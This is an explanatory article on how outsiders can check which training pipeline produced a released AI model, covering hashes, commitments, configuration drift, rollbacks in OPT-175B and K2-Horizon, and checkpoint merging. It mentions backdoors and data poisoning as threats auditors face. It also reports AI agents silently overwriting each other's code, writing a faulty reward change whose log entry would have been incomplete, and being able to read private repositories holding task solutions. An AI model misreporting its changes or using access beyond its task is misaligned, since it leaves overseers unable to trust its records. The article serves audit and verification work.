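# Verifying which training pipeline produced a released AI model

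## What a claim about a model's training says

A developer who releases an AI model usually publishes the model's weights and a description of how the developer made it. The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. The description is often a model card, a document that covers the model's training, intended use and test results. A training claim is the statement that a particular training pipeline produced a particular set of weights. The pipeline is everything that determines the weights: code, configuration, data and their order, random seeds, the software and hardware environment, and any human intervention during the run.

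Outsiders rely on claims about a model's training for different purposes. A company may want to know that nobody planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a rare input triggers. An author may want to know whether a book was in the training data. A government may want to know the total computing power used and whether the training text included code for cyberattacks, two of the facts listed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs. Some laws already require developers to describe their training, but outsiders still have to take the developer's word for it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, points out that nobody can check billions of weights the way a programmer checks source code, so a false or partial account of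 the training could pass unnoticed.

### One training step

Training begins with weights set to random values, or copied from an earlier model, and changes them a little at a time. In each step the computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error, and works out for every weight how a small change would affect that error (the gradient). A rule called the optimizer then adjusts the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, so an adjustment depends on earlier batches as well as the current one. These averages make up the optimizer state. One step is then

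(Wₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) = f(Wₜ, Oₜ, Bₜ)

where Wₜ stands for the weights at step t, Oₜ for the optimizer state and Bₜ for the batch of data. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, use the same picture in a protocol for settling disputes between hired trainers: the weights and optimizer state are the state of a machine, and a training step moves the machine from one state to the next.

The code, configuration and environment together determine f. The code defines the model's architecture and the optimizer's rule, the configuration sets values such as the learning rate (how large the adjustments are), and the environment (the software libraries and processors) determines how the machine rounds its arithmetic. A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, usually determines the starting weights and the order of the batches. If a step draws random numbers, the state also includes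 the generator's position.

The final weights come from applying f repeatedly, each time to the previous step's output. If an engineer changes the learning rate at step 60,000, the later steps use a different f, which affects the final weights. A training claim that gives a single configuration is then wrong about those later steps, even if every value in it was correct at launch.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimizer state, at one point in the run. For a model with one billion parameters (individual weights) stored at four bytes each, the weights take 4 gigabytes and Adam's averages another 8. Saving both after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 petabytes, so developers save far fewer checkpoints. They usually release only the final weights, and an outsider with only these weights cannot compute even the next step. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a study that tests neural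 networks on physical data, warns about its own release that weights-only files cannot restore the full state of training.

### Three questions that people run together

1. Are these the files that the developer published?
2. What does the developer say produced them?
3. Did that pipeline in fact produce them?

Someone who downloads a model from a public hub has good reason to check that the files are authentic, because an attacker may have replaced them or uploaded others under a similar name. Cryptography can confirm this with little computation. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for signing models, but says clearly that a signature alone gives a user no information about how the publisher produced the model, including how it was trained.

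A developer may publish little about how it trained a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) groups what a training claim can cover into six categories: the data and their versions; the training code and its configuration; the software environment; hyperparameters, such as batch size and learning rate; the type of processor and its drivers; and records of the run itself, such as start and end times and a fingerprint of the logs. The paper adds that developers rarely bind such claims cryptographically to the model's files, so even a full description usually isn't tied to a particular set of weights.

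It is much harder to establish whether the stated pipeline produced the files. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) formalized this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A trainer makes the claim and a verifier checks it. The trainer gives the verifier a dataset D, the settings M, the final weights W* and a series of intermediate checkpoints. A sound test accepts an honest account with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If an account gives a false dataset, the test rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ₂, and this must hold for any such account that a trainer could feasibly construct. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

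False accounts of training are easy to construct. For example, a trainer can claim that the run started at the final weights, W*, so no training was needed to reach them. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for two properties. Under the rules of the test, the trainer must be unable to find a second dataset and settings that would honestly lead to the same weights (uniqueness), and the verifier must be able to detect checkpoints that did not come from the stated training (faithfulness). A government that routinely checked claims by rerunning all the training would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits. Even then, small differences in hardware arithmetic normally keep two honest runs from ending at identical weights.

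### Digests, Merkle trees, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called the file's digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. NIST, the US standards agency, calls its hash functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two files with the same digest. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its digest, so equal digests are very strong evidence that two files are identical. Unequal digests are weak evidence about how two models differ, since a rounding difference in one weight produces a mismatch just as a wholly different model does. Hashing takes little compute compared with training. Arun and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a one-billion-parameter model. At that rate, hashing after each of 100,000 steps would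 take about 70 hours, and the digests would fit in 3.2 megabytes.

A Merkle tree condenses many digests into one. Each leaf is the digest of one item, such as a checkpoint, and each node above is the digest of its children, up to a single root that changes if any leaf changes. With 100,000 leaves the tree is about 17 levels deep, so a developer who has published only the root can prove that a checkpoint belongs to the record by showing the checkpoint and 17 digests from the tree. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses the tree to compare two runs. If the roots differ, the parties work down from the top to find where their records first diverge.

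A commitment is a published digest that fixes data in advance without revealing it. A developer can commit to a dataset and a seed before training, then disclose them later to an auditor, who recomputes the digest to check that it matches. Short or guessable data need a secret random value mixed in, because otherwise anyone could hash the likely candidates (such as every seed from 0 to a million) and look for a match. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose commitments that would let a developer prove that one document was or was not in a committed dataset while keeping the rest private. Showing that the training run used that dataset, and no other, requires separate evidence.

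A digital signature ties a digest to a person or organization. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact digest. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, tied to the file's digest. Others can later hold the signer to the statement, which has some deterrent value, but a developer can sign a false statement just as easily. All these tools also depend on certain computations staying infeasible. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials confirmed a new and valid discovery in December 2026 that affects some algorithms in current use. The officials declined to identify the algorithms and saw no immediate threat.

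### Honest, selective and lying trainers

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on who trained the model. The mildest case is an honest developer with incomplete records. *TabOmics* (2026), which introduces a model for biological data tables, provides recipes, settings and seeds for every training stage, but reports that rerunning them does not reproduce the released weights bit for bit. The developers had not configured their processors for exact repetition. In several stages they had also not yet fixed one of the seeds that Python uses, so nobody can regenerate the artificial training tables from the recorded seeds alone. A verifier would be wrong to treat this mismatch as proof of dishonesty.

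Other developers leave things out. Aguirre and Millet argue that competitive pressure gives even well-meaning developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made to get it working. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that honest publishers may also want to keep their training data secret. If every statement on such a developer's model card is true, checking them one by one won't reveal what was left out. The verifier also needs evidence that the card lists every step between the starting weights and the released ones.

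A trainer may also lie. Arun and colleagues distinguish lazy trainers, who do less training than promised and deliver an approximate result, from malicious ones, who poison the data or insert a backdoor. Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, assumes a "covert adversary", who cheats only when detection is unlikely. Under that assumption, a verifier can deter lying by checking a random part of the run instead of all of it.

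Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) reply in *OPEN-1B* that a few items are enough to plant a backdoor. Both points seem right, so a check can be good at exposing a trainer who swapped a tenth of the data but nearly useless against one who planted a backdoor, which is the sabotage a buyer fears most.

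*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out material deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible.

### Degrees of disclosure

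What an outsider can check also depends on what the developer discloses. Donaghy and colleagues describe three established levels of disclosure and add a fourth, "fully auditable", with their own model, Open-1B, as the example.

| What the developer provides | What an outsider can check | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface only | The model's answers to chosen inputs | The weights, the pipeline, and whether the same model answers next week |
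| Open weights | The files' digests and signatures; behavior under any test; likeness to other released models | The data and the way the developer used them |
| Open weights, data and code | The contents of the stated dataset; whether the recipe yields a similar model | Whether this recipe and dataset produced these exact weights |
| All of these, plus checkpoints and software that make every step exactly repeatable | Any single step, bit for bit | Steps that nobody has yet replayed |

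Developers' own labels are a poor guide to these degrees. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) criticizes "openwashing", which means calling a model open source when the developer has released little beyond the weights. The framework separates openness, which concerns licenses, from completeness, which concerns how many of 17 components a developer has released. Only the top of its three classes requires training datasets and intermediate checkpoints.

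Even a full code release leaves out part of a model's training history. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, released with its weights and full training codebase. The developers also hold internal logs and checkpoints, which they say record how the weights were produced in more detail than the code can. An outsider with the code can follow the training method but would need the logs to trace the actual run.

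*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of compressed model files, defines a file as "bit-exact verifiable" if an independent party can recompute a file with the same digest using only the disclosed inputs. The definition also suits the verification of training pipelines in general. Under it, a file counts as unverifiable until its producer discloses the inputs needed to reproduce it.

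### An invented release

Suppose a developer releases Larch-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 100,000 steps. These figures are realistic, since Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained for 80,957 steps. The developer's model card lists a code commit (which identifies a saved version of the source code), the name of a configuration file, the digest of the dataset, and a seed. Few model cards include this much, but this one still leaves all of the following undetermined.

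- Engineers can launch a run from a copy of the code with edits that they never saved to the repository, so the commit may not match the code that ran. The researchers behind *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), who trained 400 networks, guarded against this by storing with each commit a list of the files modified since.
- Command-line options can override the configuration file, software defaults fill whatever it omits, and somebody may have changed a value halfway through. The run records for *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* hold the exact command line and the resolved configuration, meaning the values left after all overrides.
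- The dataset's digest fixes its bytes but not the sequence of batches B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. With conventional data-loading software, Donaghy and colleagues note, a different number of parallel workers gives a different order. Nor does the digest show that the run used the whole dataset, or nothing besides it.
- One seed may not govern every random choice, and processors from different makers draw different numbers from the same seed.
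- The card has no entry for library versions or for the type and number of processors. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of graphics processor with the same software version, the same seed and the available settings for repeatable arithmetic, and still obtained different results.
- The starting weights W₀ may have been random, or may have come from another model that the developer does not mention.
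- The 100,000 steps may have run without a break or in pieces, with restarts from earlier checkpoints. Engineering problems split even the Open-1B run into seven segments.
- The released file may be the last checkpoint, an earlier one, or the product of further processing. Harmless processing matters too: as *PDE-OBS* records, removing the optimizer state from a checkpoint changes the file's digest, so a verifier needs a record that maps the old digest to the new.

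The card also lacks a digest of the weights, so the developer could attach it to any other model with the same architecture and number of parameters without any conflict between the card and the files. Adding a digest would tie the card to a single set of weights, but readers would still have to trust the developer's claim that the commit, configuration, dataset and seed had produced them.

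## Code edits and configuration changes during a training run

Most training teams keep three records of a run. A commit identifies the code, a configuration file holds the settings, and an experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases or Aim logs the loss (the model's measured error) during training and often the launch settings. Developers usually fill in a model card from these records. But over weeks or months of training, engineers fix bugs, lower learning rates, return to earlier checkpoints and swap data. These changes cause configuration drift, a gap between the recorded settings and the settings in use.

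The table covers seven common departures from the record and what each record holds afterwards if the team takes no special care.

| Departure | Commit | Configuration file | Experiment tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted code edits | The last saved version, without the edits | Nothing about the code | The commit, sometimes with a patch showing the edits |
| Settings overridden at launch | Nothing | The values before the override | The values in force, if the code logs them after the override |
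| Defaults that change with a library version | Library versions, if the repository fixes them | Nothing about settings it omits | Library versions at best, seldom the default values |
| A patch at a restart | The new code, if the engineer saved it | Either the old values or the new ones | Often a second run with no link to the first |
| A rollback that skips or repeats data | Nothing | Nothing | Two loss curves with overlapping step numbers |
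| A new data mix | The code that loads the data | Only the mix in the latest file | A jump in the loss |
| A live change to a reward or grader | The original grader | The starting values | A jump in the reward |

### Before the first step

If engineers launch a run from code with uncommitted edits, some trackers store a patch of the differences along with the commit. An ordinary patch leaves out files that nobody has added to the repository, so a new data filter in a new file can be missing from the record. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* stored a list of modified files with each commit. A verifier could use that list to detect such edits, but not to recover the missing lines.

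Unsaved edits can also leave the code inconsistent. *Confining Nondeterminism* (Kim and Ailamaki, 2026) describes an invented but realistic project in which a researcher interrupts an AI agent halfway through a change to two files, leaving the training script with a new split of the data and the evaluation script with the old one. Both scripts run without an error, but every accuracy figure from then on is meaningless because the model is tested on examples from its training data. At another point in the project, two agents rewrite the training script at the same time, and one silently overwrites the other's work.

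Command-line overrides are easier to record. The tracker needs to log the settings after the program applies the overrides, because the configuration file doesn't include them. This may take only a one-line change to the training script.

Changes to a library's defaults are harder to track, because they can affect a run without anyone editing its code or configuration. In 2022, version 1.12 of the training library PyTorch turned off by default a faster but less precise way of multiplying matrices on Nvidia processors. A team that upgraded and reran an old, unchanged configuration file would have trained with different arithmetic. In Kim and Ailamaki's example, the researcher later tries to restore an earlier, better setup. She recovers the code from her chat history, but not the library versions or the order of the data, and she never quite reproduces the old result.

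### Patches at restarts: OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in the winter of 2021–22 and was unusually open about the repairs it made during training. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months on 992 graphics processors, and they estimate that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. These restarts need not have affected the result. If the software restores the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data, training continues as before, apart from the small numerical variation that any rerun can show.

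The engineers' response to loss divergences did affect training. When the loss climbed out of control, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which they picked by hand. They looked for a point where the loss scalar, a factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, was still at least 1.0, and after which the signals in the model's last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. Early in the run they also cut the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer and went back to the original one, reset the loss scalar, and moved to a newer version of Megatron, the library that split the model across processors. The new version made the run faster and more stable, so a library upgrade that a configuration file might not mention changed how the model trained.

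Zhang and colleagues give the planned learning rate, which rises for 2,000 steps and then declines steadily to a tenth of its peak, and separately plot the rates that they actually used. Anyone who followed only the plan would train a different model. In the notation used earlier, where f is the rule for one training step, a run like this has no single f. It is a series of segments:

Sᵢ = Fᵢ(Cᵢ)

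Here Cᵢ is segment i's starting checkpoint, Fᵢ repeatedly applies the segment's code and settings to its batches, and Sᵢ is the resulting weights and optimizer state. After a rollback, Cᵢ is earlier than the last checkpoint of the previous segment. A verifier therefore needs to know every segment's starting checkpoint, code, settings and first batch.

The OPT-175B model card refers readers to the paper's sections on training instead of listing the changes made during the run. Zhang and colleagues call the released codebase "the final source of truth" for many implementation details, but an outsider can't tell from the codebase alone which version was running on which day.

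Meta also released the engineers' logbook, which covers the training process day by day, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B*. *OPT 175B*, a web page of notes on the model, gives the logbook's length as 114 pages. It dates the run from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, which is 63 calendar days, although one of the lead engineers spoke of 56 days of training. The page's writer had not searched the logbook for an explanation of the difference. A logbook like this is valuable evidence, but someone has to read it closely and turn it into a list of segments before it can support a check.

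Few developers publish even a logbook of the changes they make during training. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from 2 to 40 billion parameters, says that complete logbooks have come out only "on rare occasions". Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers leave such details out because they cannot afford to test the effect of each change separately. The effects of changes can be hard to separate in small runs too. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model with 2.5 billion parameters whose developers lowered the learning rate, changed the data mix and lengthened the context at the same time. The paper acknowledges that the loss curve cannot show how much each change contributed.

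A model card may mention no restarts because there were none. Both stages of the Agaram run, about 148 hours of training in total, finished without a restart. Even at OPT's scale, the amount of repair varies considerably. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes training a 176-billion-parameter model, reports one or two processor failures a week but only one loss spike, from which the model recovered quickly. It also says that the run needed less human intervention than OPT-175B's.

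### Rollbacks at K2-Horizon

The most detailed current record of restarts comes from K2-Horizon, a family of six open models that the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026. The largest has 375 billion parameters. The developers call it a restart when they resume training from the latest checkpoint and a rollback when they resume from an earlier one. They saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a restart loses at most about 250 steps of work.

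*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 40 rollbacks of the family's largest model in 450,000 steps of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The deepest went back 4,217 steps. In mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data, the run restarted 30 times and rolled back three times, by at most 1,249 steps. The developers rolled back the 7-billion-parameter model 43 times, once by 22,124 steps, which was further than any rollback of the largest model.

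Of the 40 pre-training rollbacks, 35 followed a spike in the loss. A monitoring program checked the loss every half hour and relaunched the run if ten consecutive steps all exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. Engineers also manually rolled the run back further. The loss thresholds are part of the training pipeline because they help determine which version of the run continues, but a configuration file for the model and optimizer would not normally include them.

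A training run's history can include dozens of restarts and several rollbacks. In one case, the loss spiked from roughly 0.9 to 18 at around step 199,555, so the run went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten resumptions, six attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of those six spiked there again. The run passed this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. More spikes followed, and the run resumed more than 40 times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue. The original run had also passed through step 196,000 before the first spike, so a bit-for-bit repeat from there would have spiked again. Something must have differed the second time, perhaps only the rounding.

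In the first phase of pre-training, 184 of 267 spikes (69 percent) occurred on branches that the developers later abandoned, so they did not affect the final model. The tracker's logs include both these branches and the accepted path, so a reader has to know which rows to discard. *Reversible Foundations* reports a smaller overlap of this kind. The first run's log ends at step 3,009, but that checkpoint was corrupt, so the next run started from step 2,909 and the logs contain two different versions of the hundred steps between. To prevent one likely confusion, the developers tied their headline loss to a specific released checkpoint, step 5,161.

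K2-Horizon's developers distinguish automatic restarts from interventions, meaning deliberate human changes to configuration, data or code. But they sort the resumptions they count by how far the run went back, whatever the cause, so the counts don't show how often somebody changed the recipe. Restarts from the latest checkpoint and deep rollbacks could both have come with or without new settings.

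A rollback can also change which data the model sees. Suppose a hypothetical model, Larch-1B, reaches step 60,000 and goes back to step 58,000. There are at least three possibilities for which data it sees next.

- The software restores its position in the data, and the model trains on the same 2,000 batches again. The abandoned branch has no effect on the weights, so the final model has seen each batch once.
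- The software carries on from where it had reached in the data. The final weights then owe nothing to those 2,000 batches, which trained only the abandoned branch. Engineers sometimes want this, because they suspect the batches of causing the trouble.
- The software starts again from the beginning of the shuffled data, and the model sees early batches twice.

The dataset's digest is the same whether the released weights were trained on a book once, twice or never, so an author who finds a book in the committed dataset cannot tell from the digest which happened. To show this, the record must include the data position at every restart.

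### Changed data mixes

K2-Horizon's developers also changed the largest model's training data partway through pre-training. The first phase ran for 210,000 steps on 7.05 trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The second ran for 240,000 steps on 8.05 trillion tokens, with more web text and with some of the source code replaced by worked reasoning about programming. The developers carried only the weights, not the optimizer state, into the second phase, and raised the learning rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps.

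The developers also restarted the step counter, so "step 200,000" could mean either of two checkpoints that are 210,000 steps of training apart. The average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different data, but someone who saw only the loss curve might suspect a fault. *K2-Horizon* explains all this, and the release includes the logs, data and code. A model card that gave only the total of 15.1 trillion tokens and the final data mix would be wrong about nearly half of the run.

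Developers sometimes decide the training schedule during the run. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers watched test scores during training. When the scores stalled, they cut the learning rate by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) or moved to the next of six data mixes. The timing of these changes differed between model sizes, and no configuration file written at launch could have contained it. If a developer uses a benchmark to decide when to change the data, the final score on that benchmark is no longer a fully independent test.

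### Live changes to graders and rewards

After pre-training, many developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a short program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer. Like the data, the grader determines what the model learns, but someone can change it without altering any file in the dataset.

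AI agents now edit code and configuration during training runs. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a system in which four agents monitor a run, three propose and debate changes, and one decides whether to apply them. The system applies "hot" updates between two steps without stopping the run. For "cold" updates, it stops the run, changes the code or data, and resumes from a checkpoint.

In one run, on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, the agents applied 20 changes in 273 steps, 17 of them hot, and later withdrew four. Ten changes concerned grading or data, nine adjusted parameters and one altered the reward. The agents did not change the recipe for the first 100 steps. At step 101 they repaired how the grader matched answers to multiple-choice options. From step 108 they raised, in four stages, a coefficient that encourages varied answers, and at step 111 they added a small penalty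 for repetitive wrong answers. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 41.6 percent, against 31.3 percent for a run with the original recipe. A card that described only the starting recipe would be accurate for about a third of this run and would omit the changes that probably explain much of its success.

In a second experiment, on the model LongCat-Flash-Lite, the agents repaired the grader four times and twice tightened a limit on how far the model could move from its starting behavior. They did this without any restarts, so records that rely on restarts would miss even more than in the first experiment. By step 64, accuracy had risen from 65.5 to 73.2 percent, while in the comparison run with the unrepaired recipe it had fallen to 56.1 percent.

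A third run trained a coding agent for 14.7 days and recovered from 11 failures. During the run, the supervising agents cut the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁶. They also repeatedly changed the pool of training tasks, from more than 700 at the start to 656, then 453, then 456, with a final selection of 271. To go from 453 to 456, they brought back 58 tasks and removed 55 others.

The system keeps better records than most human teams do. It logs the step at which each change took effect and the version of the source code, and it links each resumed run to its parent checkpoint. But its method of applying hot updates allows a new kind of drift. Each update is a file containing the full set of active overrides, and any setting that the file resets to empty returns to its launch value. An agent that changes one setting therefore has to repeat all the earlier changes that should stay in force.

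A log entry can also misdescribe what a change does. In one case, an agent wrote a new reward function that was supposed to remove a penalty for answers cut off at the length limit. If a lookup in the code failed, the function also removed the penalty for repetition. Another agent noticed the error before the change went live. Tang and colleagues later replayed both versions on four small test cases, and in the two with repetition, the faulty version returned 1.0 instead of the correct 0.3. If the faulty version had gone into the run, a log entry reading "removed the length penalty" would have been honest but incomplete. A verifier therefore needs the grader's code as well as a description of the change.

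### A journal for live changes

Experiment trackers mostly record how the loss changed. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that also records who changed a setting and when. In the paper's example, a researcher lowers the learning rate from 3×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁵ while training a small language model.

1. Before the run, the developer registers the learning rate as a setting that people may change, with one function that reads it, another that changes it and, optionally, a permitted range.
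2. The researcher submits the new value. The software gives the request an identifier and puts it in a queue, along with its source, its arguments and the time. A script or an AI agent would use the same queue.
3. The training loop reaches a control point, a place between steps that the developer has chosen, and the software takes up the waiting requests one by one.
4. It converts the new value to the right type, moves it inside the permitted range if necessary, and calls the developer's function to change the optimizer.
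5. It writes the result to a journal, either as a success or as a failure with an error message. Every entry has a sequence number, and measurements and saved checkpoints go into the same journal.
6. The next training step begins with the new value in place.

The journal shows, in order, the loss before the change, the request, its outcome and the loss afterwards. Requests to load an earlier checkpoint go through the same queue, so the journal can document rollbacks too. The journals from five demonstration projects summarize 1,207 successful actions in the rounds that an AI agent guided. The published journals leave out the hardware, running time and step-by-step measurements, so they would not be enough to reconstruct those runs.

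The journal records only the settings that the developer registered and the requests that passed through the queue. If an engineer stops the job, edits the data loader and restarts the job, the journal does not record the edit. A change to the learning rate made this way might appear, because the software records the values of registered settings when a session starts, but the entry would not show who made the change or why. Zhang, Pan and colleagues also leave developers to check the functions that carry out custom actions. A function that updated only half of the optimizer's parameter groups could still report success. The trainer also controls the journal file. A signature or a published digest would expose later alterations to the file, but would not supply entries that the software never wrote.

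### The edit at step 40,000

Suppose the configuration file for Larch-1B sets a constant learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ after a short warmup. At step 40,000, progress slows. An engineer stops the job, changes the rate to 1×10⁻⁴ in the working copy, and restarts from the checkpoint at that step. The experiment tracker logs the restart as a second run with the new value. Months later, a colleague writes the model card from the first run, so the card lists the original commit and configuration even though the remaining 60,000 steps used a third of the stated rate.

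Edits of this size are common. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, reports that the learning rate was held at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps and then cut to 0.0005 because improvements were slowing. Because the change is reported, a reader can include it when repeating the run.

For Larch-1B the discrepancy begins with the very next step. The Adam optimizer changes each weight by

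ΔW = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square (with a standard correction), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A verifier who loads the checkpoint at step 40,000 and applies the stated configuration to the next batch gets the same m and v as the engineer did, but a change three times as large. The weights no longer match. From then on the gradients differ as well, because the two models are no longer in the same place, and nobody can correct the final weights by rescaling them.

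Many readers of the card can ignore this edit. It did not add or remove any documents, so it doesn't affect whether a particular book was in the training data. It also did not change the number of steps or the size of the model, so estimates of the computing power used still hold. If the engineer had instead rolled the run back to step 38,000, it would have computed 102,000 steps to reach step 100,000, and an estimate based on the final step count would be about 2 percent too low. A company that has tested the released model for its own purposes can also ignore the learning rate change, because it tested the weights it will use.

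The edit matters to a researcher who wants to repeat the training or compare learning rates across models, since the card would attribute the result to a setting that was in force for only 40 percent of the run. It matters even more to a verifier who recomputes parts of the run to check it, because every genuine checkpoint after step 40,000 would fail the test and a clerical mistake would make the developer look dishonest. The developer could prevent this with two lines on the card that give the configuration for the first 40,000 steps and the configuration for the rest, along with the digest of the checkpoint at which the configuration changed.

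A buyer who fears a backdoor has a different reason to care about the edit. The lower learning rate is harmless in itself, but the engineer stopped the job, changed a file and restarted without leaving any trace on the card, and somebody could have added poisoned data in the same way.

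## Steps between the training run and the released files

A complete record of a training run, including every edit, ends at the run's last checkpoint, but developers seldom release that file. They choose an earlier checkpoint or average several, train the result further, sometimes merge separately trained models, and convert the weights to fewer bits. A verifier has to follow these steps too.

Averaging, merging and conversion are arithmetic on finished files. A verifier who holds the inputs can usually repeat them with little compute, and often exactly. Further training is as compute-intensive and inexact to repeat as the main run. After pre-training K2-Horizon's 375-billion-parameter model, its developers averaged four checkpoints, trained the average for 57,000 more steps, made five specialized copies with reinforcement learning, merged the copies, fine-tuned the merged model and converted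 the result into two smaller formats.

### Choosing and averaging checkpoints

If a developer has committed to a digest of every checkpoint, a verifier can compare digests to confirm which checkpoint the developer chose. The reason for the choice is harder to check. For example, one of the five specialized copies learned to search the web, and its average reward stopped rising after step 20 of 40, so the rewards alone gave little reason to prefer one late checkpoint over another.

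The developers averaged checkpoints because they had kept the learning rate at its peak until the end of pre-training. At a high rate the weights keep moving around a good solution without settling, and an average cancels much of that movement. The next stage began from

W̄ = (W₂₃₅₅₀₀ + W₂₃₇₀₀₀ + W₂₃₈₅₀₀ + W₂₄₀₀₀₀) / 4

where the subscripts are step numbers in the second phase of pre-training. No training step produced W̄, so a verifier who looks for the next stage's starting point among the run's checkpoints will not find it. The recipe also varies within the family: the developers averaged six checkpoints for the 32-billion-parameter model and none for the smallest.

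Computing the average takes about 1.5 trillion arithmetic operations, a few seconds' work for one graphics processor. Loading the files takes longer, since four copies at two bytes per weight come to about 3 terabytes. To match the released files bit for bit, the verifier also has to know which number format the developers used for averaging. They trained with a 32-bit master copy of the weights but released 16-bit files, and averaging before rounding can give slightly different results from averaging after it.

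Repeating an average also requires the checkpoints that went into it, so a developer who wants outsiders to be able to do this has to keep them deliberately. The developers of this run later cleared most of its checkpoints from the cluster, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Of the four checkpoints in the average, only the one at step 240,000 is at a multiple of 5,000.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

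The last round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, took 8.6 days and used 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the pre-training total. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a command line, the model solved 37.8 percent of tasks after mid-training, 46.1 percent after the merge and 70.2 percent after fine-tuning. An account of pre-training alone would therefore miss much of what users notice, even though pre-training used most of the computing.

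Two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated most of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning examples. The release includes the pre-training data, but for the later stages it provides programs to regenerate the data instead of the data itself. Random sampling produces different text each time, so a regenerated dataset would resemble the original but not match it. Without the original text, a verifier cannot repeat even one fine-tuning step exactly.

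In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during the run by attempting tasks. For the agent tasks, *K2-Horizon* describes a system that did not wait for slow attempts. It put finished attempts into batches as they arrived and sent new weights to machines that were still generating, so an attempt could begin under one version of the weights and end under another. The developers dropped any attempt with a part generated by weights more than five versions old. The speed of the machines therefore affected which data the model learned from.

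The search specialist also queried the live web, where pages change, and other models judged answers and simulated users. A verifier could recompute the weight updates from a record of every attempt, its score and its place in a batch. The developers' archive of agent behavior would not be enough, because it keeps messages and tool calls but omits the token IDs and probabilities that the optimizer used.

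Mistakes in the task environment can also matter. An access token initially, and mistakenly, let agents read the developers' private repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. A verifier who corrected the token's access and repeated the training could reward different behavior.

### Merging separately trained models

The five specialist models covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including admitting ignorance). The developers combined them by merging their weights, which took a few minutes. Training one model to imitate all five would have left the verifier with another training run to check.

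The parts of the network that process every token were merged with a method from *ISO* (2026) that needs only the checkpoints, with no new data or training. The method uses singular value decomposition (W = UΣVᵀ) to split each weight matrix W into directions, U and V, and strengths, Σ. It keeps the strengths from the specialists' common starting model, combines the specialists' changes to the directions, and rebuilds the matrix.

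For the remaining weights they used a simpler rule called RAM:

W*ⱼ = W₀ⱼ + the mean of (Wᵢⱼ − W₀ⱼ) over the specialists i that changed weight j by more than 10⁻⁵

Here W₀ is the starting model and Wᵢ is specialist i. If two specialists raised a weight by 0.002 and 0.004 and the other three did not change it, the merged weight rises by 0.003. If only one specialist changed a weight, the merged model keeps that change in full.

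A verifier who applies the RAM rule in the same precision and order can expect identical bits. Singular value decompositions are harder to reproduce exactly, because numerical libraries can differ in the last digits. For matrices computed this way, the verifier should use the developers' software and hardware or accept a small tolerance.

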